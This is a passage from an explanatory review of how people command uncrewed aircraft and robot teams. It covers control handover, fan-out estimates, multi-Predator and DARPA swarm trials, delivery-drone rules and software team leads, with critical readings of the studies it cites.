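In an earlier trial in the same simulator, pilots delegated more to the aircraft. Each pilot gave several uncrewed jets a single mission goal, and the jets negotiated the tasks among themselves. Pilots lost situation awareness, had trouble controlling the aircraft and became complacent. The later design kept the planner in the cockpit, where the pilot could see and change each assignment.

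Swarms allow even less correction. In a swarm, many simple vehicles follow local rules about their neighbours, which produce the group's behaviour. Heilemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance dropped sharply when people intervened directly in these rules. Pilots in their study therefore gave orders to one piece of software that represented the whole swarm and translated each order into swarm settings. A pilot could redirect the swarm but could not take back a single vehicle.

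### What each party needs from the other

Pilots could move tasks off their own jets because the planner accepted changes after it had assigned them. Coactive design treats this kind of give and take as the starting point for building a vehicle. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues) separates two meanings of autonomy that people often confuse. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is the freedom to do it without permission. For example, an aircraft might be able to find its own way home but not be allowed to leave its area without permission.

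Proponents of coactive design argue that earlier approaches, including supervisory control and mixed initiative, concentrate on which party gets the task or the authority to act. Mixed initiative did contribute the idea that control shifts during a task through negotiation. Coactive design focuses on how the two parties' activities depend on each other. Playing a duet is different from playing a solo, even when the notes are the same, because each musician has to keep adjusting to the other.

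A vehicle that works this way needs information about what others depend on, software that takes those dependencies into account, and functions that support them. Both parties to a dependency must also be able to support it. If a sensor operator sees a power line that is missing from the aircraft's map, the aircraft can use her knowledge only if its route software can accept it. If the software accepts only complete routes, she has to redraw the entire route to avoid the line.

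A later article on the method, whose writers included Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Sierhuis, names three requirements for such a system: observability, predictability and directability. They apply in both directions, as the flood search shows:

| Requirement | What the aircraft provides | What the commander provides |
|---|---|---|
| Observability: each can see the other's relevant state | Its position, battery level and current task | The helicopter's position and any change in her aims |
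| Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions | Regular search lines with turns where she expects them | Notice that she may soon need the aircraft elsewhere |
| Directability: each can influence the other's actions | A way to pause, change or cancel part of a task | Answers to its questions within an agreed time |

Directability determines how easily a person can take a task back. An aircraft that accepts only "do this task" and "return home" is hard to direct, because a commander who wants it to wait for one minute during a search has to cancel the whole search. If the aircraft also accepts a pause command and records where it stopped, she can interrupt the search without losing much progress.

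Coactive design requires designers to work out the dependencies for every task and vehicles to exchange more information. Each dependency can also fail. For example, if an aircraft relies on a person to confirm warm shapes and the radio link breaks, the aircraft needs another way to decide whether to stay or move on. Johnson and colleagues support coactive design with arguments and examples, but do not test whether it improves a mission.

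### Which approach suits a fighter pilot?

*Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023), by researchers at Norway's defence research establishment, compares the three approaches for an F-35 fighter pilot working with uncrewed wingmen, which are drones that fly alongside or ahead of a crewed aircraft. In the paper's example, the drones fly closer to an enemy's air defences than the fighter does, to find and possibly attack them.

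They distinguished two kinds of difficulty. Complexity is the number of things to deal with and the connections between them, here the radars, missile launchers and command posts. Dynamism is how fast the situation changes, here as enemy fighters arrive. They argued that fixed levels work well when the mission is simple and steady, because the designers can settle in advance what each party will do. When the mission is complicated or keeps changing, feedback between pilot and drones is more useful, which favours mixed initiative and especially coactive design.

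They then drew on workshops with military officers to rate how well each approach would coordinate the team and how much it would cost in planning and communication:

| Approach | Simple situation | Complex situation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels | High coordination, medium cost | High coordination, high cost |
| Mixed initiative | Very high coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost |
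| Coactive design | Medium coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

The ratings support the argument less well than Stensrud and colleagues suggest. Coactive design has the lowest coordination rating in both complex and fast-changing situations, and its advantage in a complex one is its cost. Fixed levels coordinate as well as mixed initiative in a complex situation. The clearest difference is in a fast-changing one, where fixed levels fall to medium and mixed initiative stays high. The officers also saw problems with mixed initiative, including too many exchanges between pilot and drones. A pilot in a fast fight would have to set priorities and leave the details to the software.

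These judgements are preliminary, as the researchers say, and no pilot flew as part of the study. They are probably more accurate about the time and effort each approach takes than about its effects, since officers know how long it takes to plan a mission and brief a team but have little experience of working with drones that negotiate.

In *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments*, Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2024) expect pilots to combine these approaches within a mission, using fixed assignments for predictable parts and closer exchanges where the situation changes. They apply the same idea to searches, where a drone might sweep a stable area in a pattern chosen before the flight but react to new information in an area where the enemy is moving, which may require more guidance from the pilot. In their 2023 paper, they suggest that playbooks would make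 a coactive team more predictable, because each member would know the usual next step even if someone might change it.

On this evidence, mixed initiative with a set of plays seems the most reasonable choice for a fighter, with coactive design as a method for deciding what the plays must let the pilot see and change. Confirming this would require a simulator trial that varied complexity and pace separately.

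### When control changes hands

Any of these arrangements can fail during handover. Sometimes each party acts as if the other is in control. A sensor operator who has taken over a camera may think she is also flying the aircraft, or the software may stop avoiding obstacles because it treats her input as a full takeover. Authority therefore has to be explicit for each function, and the display should show who currently controls the camera, the route and the height.

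Handover between two people's consoles can be just as dangerous. In April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze and he switched control to the sensor operator's console. The lever that normally adjusted the camera on that console controlled the engine's fuel when the console was flying the aircraft. The checklist required the pilot to match that lever's position to his own before switching, but he did not, and the switch cut off the fuel. A system could prevent this by blocking a transfer until the settings on both consoles agree.

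Resuming control also takes time. An operator who has been watching four aircraft must work out which one needs help, where it is and what it was doing. If an aircraft is flying at 20 metres per second and this takes her 15 seconds, it travels 300 metres before she makes a sensible input. A small multirotor can hover until she is ready. A jet can't stop, but its software can make it climb to a safe height or start a wide turn, and keep flying it until she confirms that she has taken over.

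The delay is longer when the person has not been following events. The Munich pilots who hardly monitored their drones would have been poorly prepared to take one over. A short summary could help, like the briefing that an incoming MQ-9 pilot gets. The summary would cover what the aircraft is doing, what has gone wrong and how long the person has to act.

Giving control back to the planner needs the same care. If the sensor operator flies aircraft 3 to the child in the water and hands it back ten minutes later, the planner's plan is still based on the aircraft's old position and battery level. It may send the aircraft to an area she has just searched. The planner should update its records from what she did, show her the new task and wait for her approval if it differs from the old one. She also needs to know whether the limits she set earlier, such as the height limit, still apply.

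### Orders in ordinary language

IMPACT's operators could call plays by mouse, touch or voice, but in the main evaluation they made 385 of their 388 play calls with the mouse and the other three by voice. The speech software got about 23% of words wrong when people used phrases it was designed to recognise, and about 34% of words wrong overall. At the lower error rate, if errors were independent, it would get every word of a seven-word order right about one time in six.

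Yet the same operators often chose to speak when they wanted information, for instance to ask which vehicle could reach the runway fastest. A misheard order can send a vehicle to the wrong place, but a misheard question only wastes a few seconds. The operators were sitting at a desk with a mouse in reach, so their preference for it may not hold in a cockpit. Speech is most useful to people whose hands and eyes are busy, such as helicopter pilots.

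IMPACT's speech software matched words against a fixed set of commands, and some operators complained that its syntax was restrictive. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, can handle phrasing that nobody listed in advance. Speech recognition turns the order into text, which the model receives along with a list of the available vehicles, plays and places. The model only has to fill in a form, which ordinary software checks and passes to the planner.

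Suppose the commander says, "Have two of them look over the campsite before the boats get there, and keep them under the helicopter." The form might look like this:

| Part of the form | What the model fills in | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Area search | She may want a quick look and not a full search |
| Place | Campsite | There may be two campsites |
| Vehicles | Any two with thermal cameras | "Two of them" may mean the two she was just discussing |
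| Deadline | 9:30 | The boats may be running early |
| Height | Below the helicopter's current height | The helicopter may descend |

The checking software can reject a form that names a nonexistent aircraft, sends an aircraft into a no-fly zone or assigns a thermal search to an aircraft without a thermal camera. It can't detect a valid order to search the wrong campsite. Only the commander knows which campsite she meant, so the display should show the completed form on the map before any vehicle moves.

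If the model fills in each of the form's five parts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 77% of orders will be entirely right. A useful test would report the share of orders that are entirely right, and how many of the wrong ones the checking software and the person caught before approval. It would also include orders that the vehicles should refuse. Noisy radio speech and mid-sentence corrections, such as "no, the other one, by the weir", should be tested too, because a model that does well on neatly typed orders may do much worse on these.

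### When should a vehicle ask?

The system should not ask about every doubtful word, because a commander who has to answer five questions for each order would be better off drawing the route herself. Whether it should ask depends on how likely a mistake is, how serious it would be and how busy the commander is.

Suppose an operator sends an aircraft to a campsite, but there are two, and the software estimates an 80% chance that she meant the northern one. Going to the wrong one would waste 12 minutes. Guessing would therefore waste an expected 2.4 minutes of flying (20% of 12), while a question would take her about ten seconds, so the software should normally ask. If she is talking a helicopter down through power lines, the software should wait to ask. Meanwhile, the aircraft can start towards the northern site if the early part of the route is the same for both.

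Those percentages are hard to obtain because a language model can give a confident answer that is wrong. One check is to have the model interpret the same order several times and compare the interpretations. If some name the northern site and others the southern one, the order is probably ambiguous. If they all agree, that is weaker evidence that the interpretation is right, since the model can make the same mistake every time.

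When the software asks the commander to clarify an order, the question should be easy to answer. With both campsites marked on the map, she can answer "Northern or southern campsite?" in one word, while "Please clarify the location" leaves her to work out what the problem was. The software should also say what it will do if she doesn't reply, and choose something she can easily undo. For example, an aircraft can wait over the river for an answer, but it should not drop a life raft based on a guess. An aircraft that has lost its link can't ask questions, so the commander needs to set this default before it leaves.

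## How many vehicles can one person command?

Every order a commander gives and every question she answers takes time she can't spend on another vehicle. This limits her fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can direct at once without performance falling. Researchers estimate fan-out with a short formula based on the behaviour of a single vehicle. The formula helps show where the commander's time goes, but it is easy to take its results too seriously.

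### Neglect time and interaction time

The formula uses two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance, including the time to work out what is wrong. Both depend on what counts as acceptable. An aircraft that may drift 50 metres from its search line can go longer without attention than one that must stay within 10 metres.

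Suppose a flood-search aircraft can work for 120 seconds before it needs the operator, who then spends 20 seconds on it. The aircraft repeats this cycle every 140 seconds and takes up 20 seconds of her time in each one. She can fit seven such interactions into a cycle, so the formula gives a fan-out (FO) of seven:

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

The 1 stands for the aircraft she is helping now, and the 6 for the aircraft that can fly without her help in the meantime. Doubling the neglect time with a better autopilot, or halving the interaction time with a better display, would raise the estimate from 7 to 13.

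But with seven aircraft, she is busy for all 140 seconds of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The flood operator would be busy 71% of the time with five aircraft and 57% with four, so a cautious service would assign her no more than four.

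### Adding the time that vehicles spend waiting

The basic formula also assumes that the operator attends to each vehicle the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell point out two reasons why she may not. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two vehicles need help together, one has to queue. She may also have lost track of the situation and not realise that a vehicle needs her at all. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays together as waiting time (WT) and put it in the formula beside interaction time:

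FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each flood-search aircraft waits 8 seconds in the queue and another 12 before the operator notices it, the estimate falls by three aircraft, to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

The formula adds waiting time to the length of every interaction. That makes sense when the operator has not noticed a problem, because she could have been working on it. It is less convincing for time in the queue, because she is helping another aircraft then and the formula already counts that time as interaction. Leaving out the 8 seconds of queueing gives 4.75 aircraft, which still rounds down to four, but the choice could matter where queues are long.

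Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles. If researchers measure waits with four aircraft and the formula then gives a limit of eight, the real waits with eight will probably be longer than the measured ones. The estimate is therefore most reliable near the fleet size tested.

### What happened with four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured wait times in a simulation where one person supervised four identical aircraft attacking air-defence targets on a schedule. The aircraft flew their own routes. The operator watched for problems, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and in most versions of the simulation gave the commands to arm and fire.

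Twelve people took part. None had operated uncrewed aircraft on real missions, although nine had flown as pilots. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with 13. Three people used each version of the scheduling display:

| Version | What the display did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the timetable in a table, with the next action due |
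| Passive | Showed the same timetable as coloured timelines |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes |
| Superactive | Showed the timelines, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

The superactive version matches level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Queueing delays averaged 35 seconds, while delays from problems the operator had not noticed averaged about 264 seconds. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, and others let an aircraft fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even when the total included the time operators spent solving problems.

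When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula for the harder session, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 43% drop in the flood example, from seven to four, is within that range. Predicted fan-out still fell by 36% with the superactive version, because software that fires on schedule does not help an operator notice that the schedule has gone wrong.

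The active version did worst in the harder session. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods that the software predicted. Accepting one suggestion sometimes created a new conflict, so they kept finding more to fix and lost track of the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

Only three people used each display, so one unusual person could have produced that result, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few. The finding that unnoticed problems caused a large share of the delay is more reliable, since it appeared in both sessions and did not differ significantly between displays. It suggests that designers who want a higher fan-out should work on showing which vehicle needs help before making orders quicker to give.

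### Bunched needs, linked tasks and mixed fleets

The formula uses average neglect and interaction times, so it can overestimate how many vehicles one person can command when several need attention at once. Suppose seven flood-search aircraft take off together and run low on battery together. Each needs a 20-second decision about where to land and can wait at most 90 seconds. The operator reaches the sixth after 100 seconds and the seventh after 120, too late for both. The formula still gives seven because the averages have not changed. The service could stagger the take-offs or have each aircraft land at a chosen spot if nobody answers.

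The formula also assumes that helping one vehicle does not affect the others. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their analysis of robot teams makes this assumption. But one aircraft might relay the radio signals of three others behind a hill. If the relay develops a fault and waits for the operator, she loses contact with all four. Links between vehicles can also save work. If three aircraft search as a group and one 20-second order redirects them all, she spends less than seven seconds per aircraft.

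A mixed fleet causes a third problem, because no single neglect time applies to every vehicle. Suppose the service adds a boat that needs 40 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone. The boat takes up 40% of the operator's time, compared with about 14% for each aircraft. Even with no waiting, she could direct only four aircraft along with the boat, instead of seven.

That sum leaves out the effort of switching between vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure separately how long people take to reorient themselves after a switch, but could not, because their software recorded when a person clicked on an aircraft, not when the person understood what was happening to it.

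Fleet size can also change as vehicles fail or new ones arrive. One hypothesis in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* is that workload stays high for a while after a group of robots shrinks. If so, an operator's workload would not drop right away after she lost three aircraft, and she would probably also be dealing with the cause of the losses.

In the simulations cited by Cummings and Mitchell, one operator controlled anywhere from one to 12 aircraft. That range is unsurprising, and a vehicle count means little without knowing the task, the display and how much difficulty the experimenters introduced.

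### One pilot and four Predators

In the 2000s, the US Air Force tried to increase the number of aircraft each pilot controlled on real missions. Its Multi-Aircraft Control system let one pilot fly up to four Predators from a single ground station. In the first test sorties, over southern Nevada, a pilot controlled two aircraft at once on the first two days and four on the next two. According to the US Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, an officer in the test unit said the pilots were impressed with the system, including the situation awareness it gave them.

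*Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first mission over Iraq. One pilot could attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew near stationary targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight, still far more than a single crew of two.

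The arrangement depends on three of the aircraft having long neglect times. An aircraft circling a building may need its pilot only occasionally, while an attack probably takes all of the pilot's attention for several minutes. If a second Predator finds something urgent during the attack, that aircraft has to wait or another pilot has to take it over.

Air Force Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman suggested one way to ease this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*. On many missions, he said, sensor operators could handle simple tasks, such as watching a site once the aircraft was in position, and a pilot could take over for an airstrike. This would give some of the pilot's work to sensor operators, who already have their own, and require a handover just as the mission becomes dangerous.

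Cook and Smallman counted the Predator system among attempts of "limited success" to increase the number of vehicles per operator. They gave no reasons for this judgment, which they made while arguing that control stations were already straining to support one vehicle at a time. The test pilots' praise doesn't contradict them, because a few planned sorties over Nevada would include fewer surprises than months of combat flying.

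Manufacturers and the Air Force have since returned to the idea, at least for quieter missions. *Upgraded ISR Capabilities for MQ-9 UAVs Demonstrated* (Ball, 2019) describes live flights in which General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, demonstrated software that lets one pilot control several of the aircraft while they are in transit or on surveillance. This is the manufacturer's own account. Controlling several aircraft is easier in transit than in a fight because each one needs the pilot less often.

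A NATO research group also gathered fifteen demonstrations of one operator controlling several uncrewed vehicles. Such demonstrations can show that a design works in the conditions its builders chose, but finding the operator's limit requires adding vehicles or problems until the operator starts to miss things.

### One commander and a swarm of 100

DARPA went much further with its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which sent mixed swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles through army training towns. One team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied that team's two commanders during the programme's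 final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked with a three-dimensional model of the town, without seeing the town itself. The team had written a phased plan before the mission, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. In the first phase, aircraft might photograph the outsides of the buildings while ground vehicles drove through the streets. The commander could also point at a building and order a search, and software picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras. The vehicles found their own routes, aircraft with low batteries passed their tasks to charged ones, and aircraft that had finished flew home.

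According to the fan-out formula, if 100 vehicles each needed their own 20-second interaction, each would have to operate on its own for 33 minutes between interactions. If the commander instead delegates to five groups of 20, and each group needs 20 seconds, a group has to operate on its own for only 80 seconds. The limit then applies to the number of groups, although a problem with one vehicle can still break up the pattern.

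Adams and colleagues estimated workload mostly from measurements such as heart-rate variability, posture, speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these into scores, and the researchers treated an overall score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level. The system produced an estimate every five seconds, so the data cover roughly 17 hours of work, including a little over half an hour of overload.

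Adams and colleagues also write that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which seems inconsistent with 3.2%. Adams clarified in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this happened "just for a few minutes at a time". Half an hour made up of short bursts would fit both descriptions. The commanders completed their missions, sometimes in difficult wind and temperatures.

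The study is good evidence that the arrangement is possible, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary operator would cope. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. The neural networks were trained on a different task, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. Visual workload was estimated with a model of such work rather than measured with sensors, although much of the workload for someone in a virtual-reality headset is probably visual. A workload score also can't show whether the commanders noticed every vehicle that needed them, and unnoticed problems caused most of the delay in the four-aircraft experiment.

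The exercise also simplified some of the work that takes up people's time elsewhere. Printed tags represented people, bombs and clues, and the vehicles' software could read them easily. Thermal images from a flood search are much harder to interpret. The vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so a commander could afford to lose some, and the simulated enemy disabled large numbers of them. The programme also ran missions with real vehicles, simulated ones or a mixture, so the size given for a swarm may include simulated vehicles.

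The commander also relied on other people, who changed the aircraft's batteries during the long shifts and walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled aircraft. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles in another OFFSET team: a swarm commander, a swarm operator who turned the mission plan into orders, an engineer for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. Some of these jobs came from the short battery life and the safety rules of the exercise, and might shrink with better equipment. But a ratio of one commander to 100 vehicles counts only the person giving the orders, and an organisation estimating what a swarm would cost needs to include everyone else, as with the Predator's sensor operators.

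### How many delivery drones may one pilot oversee?

Adams sees delivery drones as a natural use for this kind of supervision. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, she says that to operate at scale, delivery firms will need one person to be responsible for many drones. The technical problem is easier in some ways because a delivery drone follows a known route and nobody is trying to disable it. But it flies over people who have not agreed to take part in an exercise, so a firm can't accept losing vehicles as a swarm commander can.

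No general US rule in force in 2026 sets a fixed number of delivery drones per pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) ordinary rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, limit a person to operating one drone at a time without a waiver. Most operators also need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Larger delivery firms can seek certificates under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers, together with exemptions. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates. The number of drones a pilot may oversee therefore depends on what the FAA has approved for the firm, and a ratio approved for one company's drones and routes is a poor guide to another's.

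A proposed rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to DroneXL (2025), the FAA expects these flights to be mostly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the supervisor. It proposed requiring no pilot's certificate, because the job would no longer resemble flying an aircraft from a cockpit. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, as its deadline approached.

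ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that the FAA has drawn on flight data from BEYOND, a test programme whose first phase logged more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the pilot's sight. Totals like these help show how often drones fail, but they can't justify a particular ratio of drones to people unless the records also show how many drones each person was watching, how often that person had to step in and how long each drone waited for help.

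Waiting time matters most in bad conditions. Suppose a delivery drone flies 20-minute trips and needs 20 seconds of attention on each. The basic formula gives 60 drones per person. If a storm reaches the whole delivery area while all 60 are in the air and each needs a decision, the last drone would wait almost 20 minutes, about the length of its trip. One person can safely oversee 60 drones only if each can divert or land by itself without waiting for an answer.

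If the drones can do that, the supervisor may have so little to do that she misses a rare fault, such as a drone choosing to land on a playing field full of children. A regulator could test for this by simulating ordinary shifts with different numbers of drones, inserting such faults, and recording how many the supervisors catch in time.

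## What does a team lead do when some of the team are machines?

When a mission needs more vehicles than one person can direct, a commander can divide them among team leads, who hold the middle of the Defense Science Board's three ranks. A lead whose team includes machines must also decide how much each machine may do without approval. Some designs use software as the team lead.

### Between the commander and the vehicles

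Suppose the flood spreads to a second valley and the commander cannot follow both. She appoints a lead for the first valley and gives him the helicopter, a boat crew and the four uncrewed aircraft. She orders him to start with the low ground and find everyone still stranded before the river rises again at noon.

The lead has to turn the order into tasks, so he splits the valley into eight areas and gives each aircraft two. Knowing the purpose of the order helps him when things change. If the forecast moves the rise to 11:00, he can drop the farms on high ground without asking the commander. An aircraft that has only a list of areas can't make that adjustment, so the lead has to give it the purpose in a form its planner can use, such as a deadline and an order of priority.

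The lead also settles competing requests. The boat crew wants an aircraft to look around a bend in the river, while the helicopter pilot wants the same aircraft to check a landing site for cables. Neither knows about the other's request. If the aircraft obeys the latest order, whoever asks last gets it, so the lead needs a rule such as giving the helicopter priority.

The lead has to judge what information the team shares because radio capacity is limited. On a shared link of one megabit per second, a single live video stream could use all the capacity, but a short message giving the place, time and size of a warm shape would need about a thousandth of it. The lead might have the aircraft send messages and store their video until someone asks for it.

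Losing an aircraft forces the lead to plan again. If each area takes ten minutes to search and travel takes no time, four aircraft search eight areas in 20 minutes. Three aircraft need 30, because two of them have to search three areas each. A search that began at 11:35 would end at 12:05 instead of 11:55. To keep the earlier finish, the lead has to leave out two areas or ask the commander for another aircraft. He also has to replace anything else the lost aircraft was doing, such as relaying radio signals.

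### When the lead is lost

In a war, the enemy may shoot down the lead or jam the lead's radio. *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016), partly funded by DARPA, proposed a way of organising air missions that would survive this. It would replace an arrangement in which battle managers coordinate other aircraft with little or no help from software, over radio networks that have to be reliable.

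In one design, every aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, can help manage the mission. Battle managers lead "teams of teams" and have longer to decide, while fighter pilots lead small groups and make narrower decisions faster. Some teams last for the whole mission and others form for a single task. An aircraft can have different roles in several teams at once.

A lead can delegate only the authority that he or she already holds, and only within the commander's intent. For example, a pilot may have permission to form sub-teams of uncrewed aircraft. In the flood search, the lead might send aircraft 2 and 3 to the campsite and put the software on aircraft 2 in charge. The software could then divide the campsite between the two aircraft, but it could not send aircraft 3 to another village.

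Software would support this work in three ways. It would combine reports from many aircraft into a shared picture and send each item where it is most useful to the mission, since the network can't carry everything. It would also replan and reassign roles, and it would break each task down into actions for a vehicle.

If an aircraft is damaged or lost, leadership can pass to another member of the team. Voshell and colleagues don't specify the procedure, which is difficult because silence alone doesn't show whether a lead has crashed or only lost radio contact. A deputy may take over, and then the first lead may return ten minutes later and start giving orders as well. Designers of computer networks handle a similar problem by numbering each change of leadership. Every machine obeys the leader with the highest number, and a returning leader that sees a higher number stands down. People would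 also need to be told about the change, or the helicopter pilot might keep taking directions from the wrong person.

The design is a concept, and Voshell and colleagues report no performance data. They propose testing whether the displays are easy to use and contain what people need for their decisions. Evaluators would then add complications to simulated missions to find out whether simpler displays had made it harder for people and software to understand what was happening.

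### RoboLeader, a software lead

The US Army Research Laboratory built RoboLeader, a software lead that sits between one operator and several robots. According to Barnes and colleagues, the software supervises the robots and proposes changes when something unexpected happens, and the operator supervises the software. The laboratory tested it in simulated surveillance, policing and convoy missions, including Wright's convoy experiment on route suggestions.

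In an early version, RoboLeader helped the operator plan routes for a team of ground robots while the operator looked for targets. *Roboleader* compares operators who had four robots with operators who had eight. Those with eight detected significantly fewer targets and had significantly worse situation awareness. The number of robots also affected the workload operators reported.

This is probably because RoboLeader took over part of the route planning but left the looking to the operator. Eight robots produce twice as much to look at as four, however well the software steers them. The comparison doesn't show whether operators would have done worse without RoboLeader, since only the number of robots varied. In a later simulation that included manual control, RoboLeader redirected robots to surround moving targets, and people did better with any amount of its help than with none.

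People with better spatial ability found more targets, and in the later simulation frequent video gamers had better awareness of the mission. Barnes and colleagues concluded that organisations should fit training and decision aids to the individual.

Designers could add more layers, with several software leads reporting to another and a person at the top. Such a network could reorganise itself if a member failed. But a mistake by a software lead affects every vehicle under it. If the flood team's software lead has the wrong height for a power line, all four aircraft have it too, and a person who checks only one of them might take the other three's agreement as confirmation that the height is right.

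### Requests to borrow an aircraft

Other teams may also want to use a lead's vehicles. Roth and Schulte, at the Munich institute that built the helicopter planners, studied a helicopter pilot who had three uncrewed aircraft and lent them to ground units such as convoys. These "clients" could ask the pilot, or "host", to have a task done or to let them use an aircraft temporarily.

The effect of lending an aircraft depends on what its absence delays, as well as how long it is away. Suppose a boat crew in the flood asks for a look at a weir. Aircraft 2 is closest and would be away for nine minutes, but its search of the campsite would then end after the boats' 9:30 deadline. Aircraft 4 would be away for 14 minutes, but it is searching an empty meadow that can wait. Aircraft 4 is the better choice, but the lead would see this only by working out the effect on both aircraft's schedules.

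The Munich software worked this out. It could offer the pilot a range of workable ways to fit in the request, unranked, or propose the one it rated best. The pilot could change the proposal by choosing a different aircraft or a different place in its schedule. Roth and Schulte also designed a version that offered the best plan for each of the three aircraft, but they had no time to test it. They wanted the options to differ because a pilot who rejects a plan usually dislikes something about it, and a near-copy would have the same fault.

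*Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022) reports a simulator test with ten military helicopter pilots, who had flown almost 2,500 hours on average. Each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. To test the pilots' awareness, the experimenters froze each mission once, as Endsley does. The pilot marked the three aircraft on an empty map, then drew an area around each mark to show how unsure he was.

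| Help from the software | Time to handle a request (seconds) | Workload (0 to 6) | Error in marked positions | Size of the "unsure" area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 2.05 | 1.91 | 2.48 |
| Unranked alternatives | 17.9 | 2.30 | 1.86 | 1.97 |
| One proposal | 16.7 | 1.80 | 2.39 | 3.23 |

With a single proposal, pilots handled requests about a third faster than by hand and reported the lowest workload, but their errors in locating the aircraft grew by a quarter. Roth and Schulte suspect that working out a solution helps people remember it. Choosing among alternatives gave most of the gain in speed with no loss of awareness, but pilots found it more work, perhaps because they kept switching between options and the map changed each time.

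These differences are tentative. Roth and Schulte state that their results are not statistically significant, though they later call some of the differences significant. The manual planning times varied far more than the others, so a few very slow responses may account for much of the gap. The buttons for manual planning were also further apart on the screen. The study measured performance by speed, not by whether the pilots lent the right aircraft.

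The "unsure" areas are more encouraging. Pilots who had accepted a proposal drew larger ones, so they seem to have realised they had lost track. A lead who knows he is unsure where an aircraft is can look at the map before giving an order.

### Software in the pilot's seat

A lead may also work with software that fills one seat in a crew of people. Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues at Arizona State University studied this in a simulated ground station for one uncrewed aircraft. The navigator planned the route and knew the height and speed limits at each point, the pilot flew the aircraft, and the photographer worked the camera. They exchanged typed messages. A good photograph needed a height and speed that were within the limits and suited the camera, so nobody could take one alone.

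The group compared three kinds of team, with ten teams of each kind. In the first, the pilot was a program that simulated human thinking and could read and write simple messages. In the second, the pilot was a newcomer like the other two members. In the third, the pilot was an experienced member of the research staff who gave and requested information at the right moments.

Teams with the software pilot did about as well overall as teams of newcomers, though they photographed targets less efficiently. The teams with the experienced pilot did best. Matching beginners was still a considerable achievement for software that had to converse while flying.

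The researchers then counted how often team members offered information unasked (pushing) and how often they requested it (pulling). Teams that pushed more had better awareness and performed better. Teams with the software pilot pushed and pulled less than the all-human teams. The counts cover the whole team, so the people may have stopped volunteering information to a pilot that rarely volunteered any.

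This is a correlation, and good teams may push more information because they have time to spare. But it is plausible that pushing information helps. A photographer who hears about the next speed limit a minute early can prepare the camera, while one who has to ask will get the answer late or forget to ask.

So software that answers every question correctly can still be a poor team member. Someone has to specify what it should report without being asked, and to whom. A workable rule is to send information when it would change what the recipient does next. If aircraft 3 photographs a cable across the helicopter's landing site, the pilot needs to know at once, but the boat crew doesn't need to know. Without a rule like this, software that sends everything would bury the cable warning among messages about battery levels.

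### How a team acts through a lost link

No one can send or request information over a broken radio link. A single aircraft that loses its link can fly a stored route home, as the MQ-9 does. A team has more options because its vehicles may still be in contact with each other, but more can also go wrong.

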